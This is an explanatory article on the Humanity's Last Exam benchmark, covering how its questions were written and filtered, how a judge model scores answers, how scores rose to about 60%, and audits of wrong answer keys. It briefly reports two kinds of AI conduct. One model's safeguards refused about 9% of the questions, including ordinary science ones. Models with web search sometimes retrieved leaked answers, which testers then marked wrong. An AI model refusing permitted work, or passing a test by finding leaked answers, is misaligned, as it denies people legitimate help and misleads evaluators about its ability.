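# Humanity's Last Exam: how the AI benchmark was built, scored, corrected and used

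## Why the exam was made and how its questions were chosen

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions for testing AI models. Specialists in more than a hundred subjects wrote them, and each question has a short answer that a computer can check. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit focused on large-scale AI risks, and Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation tools, released the first version in January 2025.

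HLE is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models with one another and with earlier ones. The comparison only works while models still get a good share of the tasks wrong, and by 2024 they no longer did on the best-known academic tests.

### The older tests had become too easy

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when top models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. If one model scores 91% and another 92%, the gap is one question in a hundred, and a few mistakes in the answer key could create or hide it.

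Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a broad multiple-choice test of undergraduate-level knowledge, had reached this point. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, co-created it. When MMLU came out, models did little better than guess. Anthropic's Claude models then went from about 77% in 2023 to nearly 89% a year later, according to Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the new test, reported that the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU.

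In 2021 Hendrycks released MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model scored under 10%. Three years later scores had passed 90%, which few people had predicted, as he recalled in Scale AI's announcement of HLE's first results. Reuters noted that answers to popular benchmarks may also have ended up in training data, in which case a high score partly measures recall of the test.

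Models still scored poorly on some tests. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, scored around 21% on one version of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual pattern puzzles. Some researchers took such results to mean that tests of planning and abstract reasoning measure intelligence better than academic questions do. Hendrycks replied that ARC's visual side makes it less suitable for language models, and that the new exam would also require abstract reasoning. HLE kept the format of MMLU and similar benchmarks, which ask questions with known answers across many subjects, but raised the level from undergraduate to specialist.

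### From a conversation to a public call

Hendrycks traced the idea to a conversation with Elon Musk. In the account he gave the New York Times, repeated in McKenna's *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Musk looked at some MMLU questions, called them undergraduate level, and asked for "things that a world-class expert could do". Hendrycks was an adviser to Musk's AI company, xAI. He also advised Scale AI, his partner in the project, as noted in *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star. The exam therefore came from people with ties to the industry whose models it would test.

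The Center for AI Safety published its public call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, in mid-September 2024, days after the o1 preview was released. The deadline was 1 November, and the organisers hoped for at least 1,000 questions.

### What "last" claimed

The organisers claimed less for the exam than its name suggests. Phan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they had designed HLE to be the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". A closed-ended question has one settled answer, already known to its author. The idea was that if a model could answer thousands of such questions at expert level, another exam of the same type would have little left to measure. Phan and colleagues also called HLE "far from the last benchmark for AI" in their discussion, and other abilities, such as doing open-ended research, would still need tests.

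A year later they dropped even the narrower forecast. The two organisations and a consortium of the contributors published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in January under a new title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Its abstract replaces "final" with "expert-level", and the name "Humanity's Last Exam" appears only to explain the abbreviation HLE. The sentence about the last academic exam is gone from the discussion, leaving a hope that HLE will hasten a move towards more dynamic and open-ended benchmarks. Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature* records that one contributor, an economist, was surprised to see the paper in the journal under a "more generic" title.

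The change seems right, since an exam is the last of its kind only if nobody writes another, and making it hard can't ensure that. New benchmarks have kept appearing, including a 544-prompt reliability test from Google that Kelly (2026) announced in *Humanity's First Exam*, a name that plays on this one.

Outsiders read the word "last" in other ways. Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* repeated a suggestion by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that HLE would be the last general-knowledge benchmark that humans write and score. The part about scoring was already out of date, because a language model scores HLE. Texas A&M's *Don't Panic* (2026) said the name isn't meant to suggest the end of human relevance.

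### Rules and prizes for contributors

Each submission included the question, the answer, a rationale (the author's written solution), the academic subject, and the author's name and institution. Questions were either exact-match, where the model must produce a short string or number that matches the answer key, or multiple-choice, where it must pick from five or more options.

The organisers wanted precise, unambiguous and solvable questions, with answers that other experts in the field would accept and that a quick web search would not turn up. They ruled out open-ended questions and matters of taste. Contributors had to write their own questions, but could draw on unpublished research or combine published findings in a non-trivial way. They could also reuse questions from exams they had set if the public had no access to them.

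According to the call, a rule of thumb was that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. In early trials, questions written by undergraduates had rarely been difficult for the models. The organisers strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years' experience in a technical job, or to be doctoral students or beyond.

They also banned questions on virology and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, so HLE does not directly measure whether a model has dangerous expertise in those fields.

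Scale AI sponsored a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and the Center for AI Safety promised to list contributors with more accepted questions higher. These were good incentives for attracting academics. They also rewarded people for finding whatever current models got wrong, whether or not it was interesting, and the organisers had to rely on reviewers to judge which questions were interesting.

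### The model filter

Before a question could reach a human reviewer, frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable at the time, had to fail it. For questions with an image, the organisers used four models that could process both text and images: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For text-only questions, they added OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview.

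An exact-match question passed if every model got it wrong. For multiple choice, where a model can be right by luck, Phan and colleagues give two versions of the rule. According to their main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, but according to their appendix, all but one of the models had to fail. For example, if one of the four models correctly answers an image question with five options, the average is 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing, so the question passes under the appendix's wording but fails under the main text's. The *Nature* version keeps the random-guessing wording in its main text.

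The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts at this stage, and about 13,000 questions got through. Scale AI's announcement calls the larger figure "trial questions", and The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* also says the researchers started with 70,000 questions. "Attempts" is the safer word, since a contributor could revise a question and try it again. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options, to make a lucky guess less likely.

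Because of the filter, HLE is a sample of hard questions that a handful of models from late 2024 got wrong, rather than of all the questions that experts find hard. Those models were therefore bound to score badly on it, and the organisers acknowledge that the low early scores (under 10% at launch) were partly by design. The scores were above zero because a model's output varies from run to run, so a model may correctly answer a question it previously got wrong. The organisers could have removed such questions with further rounds of filtering but chose to leave them in.

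The filter can also let through questions whose official answers are wrong. It compares each model's answer with the question writer's, so if the writer is wrong and the models are right, the models are marked wrong and the question passes. Human reviewers had to catch these cases.

### Human review and later removals

The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions from their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, in which reviewers scored it against a standard rubric and suggested changes. This round was mainly meant to help contributors write closed-ended, robust questions, since most were academics with no particular experience of writing questions for machines. In the second round, organisers and reviewers picked out the good and outstanding questions. An organiser or an expert reviewer trained by the organisers manually approved every question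 before it entered the dataset.

Reviewers rejected some questions that every model had gotten wrong. The economist's earlier post, Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes one that asked for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of a number *n* is the product 1¹ × 2² × 3³ and so on up to *n*ⁿ, so for 4 it is already 27,648. All the models failed at fairly small values of *n*, but the human reviewers judged the question too simple. The economist sent another question with a note explaining why it was not too simple, and the reviewers later accepted it. The rejection shows that the review worked, since a long multiplication that a pocket computer could finish is a poor test of expertise.

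Under the instructions, reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. This limit is understandable, since there were some 13,000 submissions, many at research level, and a careful check of a single proof can take a specialist an afternoon. But it meant that reviewers could approve a question because it was clear, difficult and in the right format, even if only its author had worked out the answer. Since the filter also lets wrong answer keys through, there was an obvious risk of errors.

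About 6,000 candidate questions passed the first stage of expert review, according to the pipeline diagram in the *Nature* version, and the first public release contained 3,000. The organisers then ran a bug bounty, which paid people to report serious errors, and looked for questions that a search engine could answer. The model filter could not catch these because its models had no web access.

To find questions that could be answered by searching, the organisers gave the questions to models with search tools. If a model was right with search and wrong without it, they flagged the question as potentially searchable. They checked the flagged questions by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The manual step matters because a model with search might also succeed by finding a useful theorem and applying it, which is closer to what a human expert does than to looking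 up the answer.

The final public set has 2,500 questions, about one for every 28 logged attempts. The organisers also keep a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the public set, deliberately or not.

### What the finished set contains

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions. They came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers sort the subjects into eight groups, with these shares in the *Nature* version:

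| Subject group | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

The organisers deliberately emphasised mathematics because they see its problems as a test of deep reasoning that carries over to other fields. Its share of the questions was much the same in the first release, at 42%. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on mathematics. A gain of ten percentage points in mathematics alone would raise the overall score by about four points, while the same gain in chemistry would raise it by less than one.

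About 24% of the questions are multiple choice and the rest are exact-match. Around 14% need an image as well as text. The others form the text-only subset, which testers use for models that cannot process images.

One of the published sample questions, from ecology, is about how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a number. Hummingbirds have one of these bones on each side of the body, and they are the only birds in their order (the Apodiformes, which also includes swifts) that have them. The bone is a sesamoid, meaning that it sits inside a tendon, as the human kneecap does. This tendon is a broad, cross-shaped sheet through which the muscle that lowers the tail attaches to the parts it moves.

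The question is hard mostly because it requires knowing the anatomy. A reader who understands the vocabulary still needs to have dissected the bird or read the work of someone who has. A numerical answer is trivial to mark, but the number is likely to be small, so a model can guess it.

By contrast, a multiple-choice sample question from computer science needs hardly any specialised facts. Two tokens are at the two ends of an edge in a graph (a network of points and connecting lines). At each step, one token, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour of the other token's position. The solver must identify the class of graphs for which this process always settles into a single long-run pattern where every possible placement of the tokens is equally likely.

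The right option is the class of connected graphs that are not bipartite. The process does not need a regular graph, where every point has the same number of neighbours. That option is tempting because an ordinary random walk needs regularity to visit all points equally often. Here, if all placements are equally likely, then wherever one token is, the other is equally likely to be at each neighbouring point, and a step of the process leaves that unchanged. The tokens must also be able to get from any placement to any other. They cannot do so if the graph is in separate pieces. They also cannot if it is bipartite, meaning that its points split into two groups with lines only between the groups, because each token then stays in its own group.

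## How answers are scored and how fast scores rose

The organisers send each question to every model with the same instruction to give an explanation, a final answer, and its confidence in that answer from 0% to 100%. A second language model, the judge model, then compares the final answer with the answer key. Accuracy, the headline score, is the percentage of questions on which the judge model finds a match.

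### What the judge model does

Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. It extracts the final answer from a model's reply and looks for meaningful differences from the answer key. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key's. A numerical answer can be off by a small margin, but anything ambiguous or inconsistent with the key counts as wrong.

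Scoring needs a language model because the same answer can take many forms. In one example from the paper, the answer key gives cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))) and the model answers cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The two expressions are equal (for n = 3, both are 1/6), so the judge accepts the answer, whereas a program that compared them character by character would reject it.

The judge doesn't grade the explanation, so a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets full credit. If the answer key is wrong, a model with the right answer gets no credit, because the judge must follow the key.

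Testers don't all use the same judge. The organisers used GPT-4o while collecting questions. Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 to mark answers from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary of those tests. Scale AI warns on its HLE leaderboard that a different judge or prompt can change the result in edge cases, such as how precise a number has to be, and encourages testers to document which ones they used. The effect is probably small, but many leading models also have scores that are close together.

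### Confidence and calibration error

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as it expects to be. For example, half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence are correct. The organisers measure how far a model is from this with the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. They group answers with similar stated confidence into bins, then compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{RMS calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(c_b-a_b)^2}$$

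Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, *c_b* is their average confidence and *a_b* is the share that are correct.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 10 are correct. All the answers fall in one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 80 percentage points, so the calibration error is 80. Now add 100 answers at 30% confidence, of which 20 are correct. The gap in this second bin is 10 points. The average gap is 45, but the RMS error is √(½ × 80² + ½ × 10²), or about 57, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

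A model can have a low calibration error and still do badly on the exam. If it gets 5% of the questions right and always states 5% confidence, its error is zero. The judge is instructed to record 100% confidence when a reply contains no confidence score, so a model that often leaves out the score will look more overconfident than it is.

### How large a gap has to be

A model's score depends partly on which questions happened to be chosen for the exam. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 40%, the margin is about ±1.9 points on 2,500 questions and about ±2.1 points on the text-only subset.

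Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their margins of error don't overlap. In November 2026, the second to sixth models on its list scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, so all five tied for second place. The rule is stricter than it needs to be. At this level, it requires a gap of nearly 4 points to separate two models, while an ordinary significance test for two independent scores would require about 2.8. Because the models all answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question would probably detect even smaller differences.

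The margin doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key.

### The first scores

Phan and colleagues reported these results in early 2025:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort (text-only) | 13.4% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
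| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |

The model filter lowered these scores, but it can't fully explain them, because xAI's Grok 2 was not part of the filter and still scored only 3.0%.

Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed at random on those and got everything else wrong could score as much as 4.8%. Half of the models in the table scored less than that. For those models, a one-point rise might reflect only a change in their guesses.

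The 13.4% for o3-mini is well above this range, but the improvement was uneven across subjects. The model got 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions right and 15.3% of the physics questions, but only 5.2% in the humanities and social sciences. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored twice as high in the humanities but half as high in mathematics. Because mathematics makes up about two-fifths of the exam, o3-mini's overall score was well ahead.

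Those two models were tested only on the text-only subset, but this made little difference at that stage. For each of the six models with scores on both versions, the two scores were within 0.4 points of each other.

### The rise to 60%

By 7 August 2025, the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 25.3%, about three times o1's score. In text-only runs in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.4%.

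In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected scores from developers' own documents. Without tools such as web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% and its Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0%. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% in Anthropic's launch table, which the AI software company Vellum reproduced.

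Independent tests gave slightly lower scores than Anthropic reported. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers 2,158 text-only questions, with one attempt at each. In August 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, compared with Anthropic's 57.8% and 56.6%. Gaps of about two points are unsurprising when the judge and the selection of questions differ, so these results broadly support Anthropic's figures. The best score on Scale AI's list in November, 54.8% on the full set, is also close.

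Fable 5's independent score of 55.5% includes answers from an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse that also block some ordinary science questions, and Anthropic offers a fallback that passes blocked questions to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) used this fallback when it tested Fable 5 in June. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions in Artificial Analysis's tests and still scored 53%.

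Progress without tools seems to have slowed. The best score rose by about 34 points between August 2025 and June 2026, then by about 2 more by September. These figures come from different testers, so the comparison is rough. Errors in the answer key may have contributed to the slowdown, because they limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HLE-Verified* that eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on a corrected version.

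The newest models are harder to place on this scale. By the time Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* classed the original HLE as a legacy test. The firm was using HLE-Diamond, the smaller revised version, when it ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5, another new model, was tested on the original and scored 46.1% on Scale AI's list in November.

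### What tools add

A model with tools can search the web, open pages and run code before it answers. This is a different test from answering unaided, and models score higher on it. OpenAI's deep research, which has web access, had reached 26%, the figure in the title of McKenna's article, by February 2025. Six months later, no model on Scale AI's list of unaided scores had matched that.

Developers' own figures from 2026 show the difference for the same models, as R&D World and Vellum collected them:

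| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools mostly add fewer points as scores without tools rise, plausibly because stronger models already know more of the facts that weaker ones have to look up. As a result, Anthropic's scores with tools barely moved between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, while its scores without tools rose by 4 points.

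The highest figure with tools is 70.0%, which the Chinese company Moonshot reported for its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a list of published scores, the figure comes from Moonshot's launch table and covers the full set. The list does not record the software Moonshot ran the model in, so it is hard to say how much of the 5-point lead over Fable 5.1 is due to the model. The search engine, the time limit and the rules on which sites to block can all affect the result.

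Multi-agent systems, which run several copies of a model on the same question and combine their work, add another complication. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a multi-agent system. A gain that large on HLE would exceed most of the gaps between leading models.

The video-call company Zoom started its own list partly because people mixed these categories. In *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, Zoom complains that other rankings often put full-set and text-only scores side by side, and that many leave out tools.

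### The 50% forecast

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. Whether they did depends on which of these scores one counts.

For single models without tools, the forecast was a few months too early. The best text-only score in early 2026 was around 40%, and Mythos 5 scored well above 50% by June. xAI had already reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, but that score came from a multi-agent system using tools on the text-only questions, so it meets the forecast only on the most generous reading.

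The forecast was still good. The best full-set score in the paper was 8.0%, and a prediction of gains of a few points a year would have been much further off.

### Leaked answers and the private questions

The organisers published the questions so that anyone could run the exam. As a result, a model with web access may find a copy of a question, or a page discussing its answer, just by searching for an unusual phrase from it.

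The organisers had earlier removed questions whose answers were easy to find online at the time. That doesn't solve this problem, because many of the pages that now contain answers exist as a result of the exam.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss HLE, both in search and when the model tried to open a page. It then had Claude Opus 4.6 review the records of every run and flag any where the model seemed to have retrieved an answer from such a source. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong, according to Bowne-Anderson's summary. The approach is reasonable but slightly harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. It can still miss a leak if the page isn't on the blocklist and the reviewing model doesn't recognise it.

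Even with websites blocked, a model may already have seen the questions and answers in its training data. In that case, even its score without tools partly reflects recall. The organisers kept a held-out set of private questions to detect this.

In November 2026, almost two years after the exam came out, Scale AI still said it was not reporting any results on the held-out set, so the organisers' check for memorisation has produced no public evidence. Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 8% to 60% that models from several developers shared, but the public scores can't show how much it contributed. The organisers also have a second private set, built from questions that arrived after the release, and have moved some held-out questions into HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the exam.

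### Calibration as accuracy rose

Calibration errors have fallen since the first results, when they ranged from 73% to 89%. The top model on Scale AI's leaderboard in November 2026 had an error of 39%.

Calibration error falls when a model becomes less confident, but also when it stays just as confident and gets more answers right. Average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus the calibration error, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger than the root-mean-square (RMS) gap. That limit is about 92% for GPT-4o in early 2025 and about 94% for the November 2026 leader. The newer model could therefore have been as confident as GPT-4o, with its higher accuracy accounting for the whole improvement in calibration error.

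The second-place model, by contrast, scored 46.5% with a calibration error of only 20%, so its average confidence was at most 66.5%. The third model had almost the same accuracy, 46.4%, but a calibration error of 51%. The second model's confidence scores would be much more useful for deciding which answers to check by hand.

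## Wrong and disputed answers

Estimates of the share of HLE answers that are wrong or disputed range from about 15% to nearly 30%, depending on the subject, who checked the answers and what they counted as a fault.

### How filtering concentrates errors

The model filter removed questions that models could answer, but it let through nearly all the questions whose official answer was wrong. Questions with wrong answers therefore made up a larger share of the set after filtering than before.

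A hypothetical example shows how much the filter could raise the share of wrong answers. About 13,000 of the 70,000 logged attempts, or 19%, passed the filter. Nobody has measured how often the author's answer was wrong before filtering, but suppose it was wrong in 3% of attempts, or 2,100, and nearly all of those passed. The filter would stop a few, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the author. The rest would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed, more than five times their original share.

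A stricter filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. In this example, about 16% of the questions with correct keys pass. If stronger models had cut that to 5%, only about 3,400 of them would remain alongside the same 2,100 with wrong keys, which would then make up 38% of the total. A new exam built this way with better models would need much more careful human checking than HLE's five-minute rule required.

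### The biology and chemistry audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it reported that the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in those subjects directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. It also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that passed both checks.

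The Decoder's headline applies FutureHouse's figure to the whole exam, but biology and chemistry make up only about 18% of it. If every other answer were right, FutureHouse's result would mean that about 5% of HLE's answers were wrong.

The margin of error also looks too small. FutureHouse called it a 95% interval, but by the usual formula, a margin of 3.7 points requires about 580 questions. HLE has only about 450 in biology and chemistry, including those with images. A figure of 3.7 points would match one standard error for a sample of about 150. If so, the 95% margin is about ±7 points, and the true share could be from 22% to 36%.

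One of the questions FutureHouse criticised asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only five atoms of it, and nobody has measured its properties. Theorists expect it to be a solid, and some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. Published estimates of how much of each noble gas the Earth contains, including one from 2002, leave out oganesson. A chemist could reasonably answer radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, but would be marked wrong. FutureHouse also called the question trivia rather than doctoral-level research, which seems fair.

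Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, and the question's author cited a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the chapter as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials but not to ampules. An independent expert agreed that an ampule should be used immediately.

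FutureHouse suspected that a misleading slide on a California pharmacy regulator's website had caused the mistake. AI research tools often find the same slide and give the same wrong answer, one hour. A model with web access can therefore earn a point on this question by relying on the slide, while a more careful model loses it.

### The organisers' checks and their reply

The organisers had already looked for errors themselves. They checked each bug bounty report by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate. They also recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, which tests an answer much better than a five-minute review does. When a student disputed an answer, the organisers, the author and the student discussed it until they agreed.

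Phan and colleagues report an expert disagreement rate, the share of audited questions on which reviewers still dispute the answer or wording after hearing the question writer's reply. They ran two main rounds of audits, each on a sample of 200 questions. In the first, they looked for common types of imprecise question, such as those that depended on rounded numbers, and then removed or revised similar ones across the dataset. The second round, on a new sample, gave a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

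After FutureHouse published its audit, the organisers had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers said was close to FutureHouse's method. They said these rates were in line with other difficult benchmarks, and that doctors often disagree about complex health topics.

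They mainly argued that questions like these need several reviewers. In some cases, one reviewer confirmed the question author's answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They added that HLE deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' own research, some of it unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm. Finally, some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer should not expect a paper that proves the answer.

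FutureHouse objected to a question about what adult snakeflies eat because it could find no good source for the official answer, nectar. But three of the other four options come from plants or insects native to New Zealand, and the question's author ruled them out on the grounds that nobody has ever found a snakefly there. That leaves nectar and fungus, and nectar is the better guess, though the evidence for it is thin.

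The argument from laboratory experience is weaker. It may hold for some questions, but outsiders can't check those answers, and the organisers had originally asked for answers that other experts in the field would accept. It also doesn't apply to the ampule question, whose author relied on a published standard.

The 15.4% figure measures how often reviewers disagreed with an answer or question, not how often the answer was wrong. A reviewer may object to the wording of a question whose answer is right, or may be mistaken. Reviewers can also miss wrong answers. The sample of 200 leaves a margin of about ±5 points, so between about 260 and 510 of the 2,500 public questions could be in dispute.

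On biology and chemistry, the organisers and FutureHouse are closer than their estimates of 18% and 29% suggest. The organisers' figure under the looser rule is 25%, well within FutureHouse's likely margin of error. Much of the remaining dispute is about how many experts have to object before a question counts as bad. The organisers promised answers that other experts would accept, so one well-informed objection should at least prompt a second look.

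### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, released HLE-Verified, the result of rechecking all 2,500 questions.

Outside experts first judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several AI models also answered each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers then decided which questions could be used unchanged. If a question's fault looked fixable, two independent expert teams each proposed a repair. Models sometimes generated others, and the internal reviewers chose or wrote the final version.

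The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the rationale, which does not affect scoring, and the team counted even unnecessary steps as a fault in a rationale. The 73% of HLE questions that were revised or classed as uncertain are therefore not all wrong.

The team classed a question as "uncertain" if experts still disagreed about it, or if settling it would take knowledge the team didn't have. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and were cautious about fields where correctness is harder to establish. As a result, many questions in fields such as the humanities were classed as uncertain even though no one had found a mistake in them.

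The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer:

| Model | All, original | All, revised version | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
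| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every model's score but did not change the ranking, so the faults in HLE seem to have made the models look weaker than they were.

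Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident. When a model is confident and right but the key is wrong, the scoring counts this as overconfidence. After the changes, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36% on the whole set, and from 63% to 28% on the changed questions.

The table also lets us estimate how many questions the team changed in ways that could affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the changed questions and 7.8 points overall. Its score on the other questions should have stayed about the same, so the changed ones must make up about 26% (7.8/29.9) of the text-only set, or roughly 560 questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

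Even this figure overstates the share of wrong answers. Some changes only fixed notation, and in computer science, 95% of the problems with question wording were formatting faults. Gemini 3 Pro's answers also matched the original key on 19% of the changed questions, which would be very unlikely if all the key's answers to them had been wrong.

### Did the checking favour models?

Models helped find the faults and sometimes propose the repairs, and were then tested on the revised questions. An expert who sees several models agree on an answer may accept it too readily. If so, some of the gain in scores would come from changing the answer key to match answers models already gave.

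Zhai and colleagues were aware of the risk. They didn't treat agreement between models as proof, and human experts made the final decisions. There is also little sign that Alibaba favoured its own products, since its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points and four of the other six models in the table gained more.

Evidence from an older benchmark suggests that models can help find wrong answer keys. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and examined 69 on which the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong on 63 and the models' answer was right on 61, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a wrong key on HLE, because the models of early 2026 missed more than half of its questions, while leading models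 get about nine in ten MMLU questions right.

For example, one of the published revisions is to a question about speculative decoding, a method for speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next pieces of text, and the target model accepts or rejects each one. The chance of acceptance is the target model's probability for that piece divided by the draft model's, capped at 1. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if someone uses the same model in both roles as a sanity check.

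The original answer was a little less than 1, because graphics processors do the calculation differently in the two roles and the rounding errors don't quite match. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the ratio of two identical probabilities is 1. This is the textbook answer and probably the one most models would give. But an engineer who ran the check could well see a number slightly below 1, so the original answer is defensible, and it reflects the practical experience that the organisers wanted HLE to include.

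After revision, Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of the changed questions right, but the table implies only about 24% on the others. We would expect this gap if the repairs were biased towards models' answers. But the filter would also produce it, because a question with a wrong answer didn't have to be hard to get into the exam. Experts who hadn't seen any model's answer could separate the two explanations by solving a random sample of the changed questions.

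### Mathematics and physics

Mathematics is HLE's largest subject, but nobody seems to have published a separate audit of it. The best figures come from HLE-Verified, which kept 668 questions from all subjects unchanged. Among the remaining mathematics questions, more than 92% were soundly worded, but 36.8% had a wrong answer. If mathematics made up the same share of the 668 as it does of HLE, about 27% of all mathematics answers would be wrong. This estimate is rough because the actual share could be quite different.

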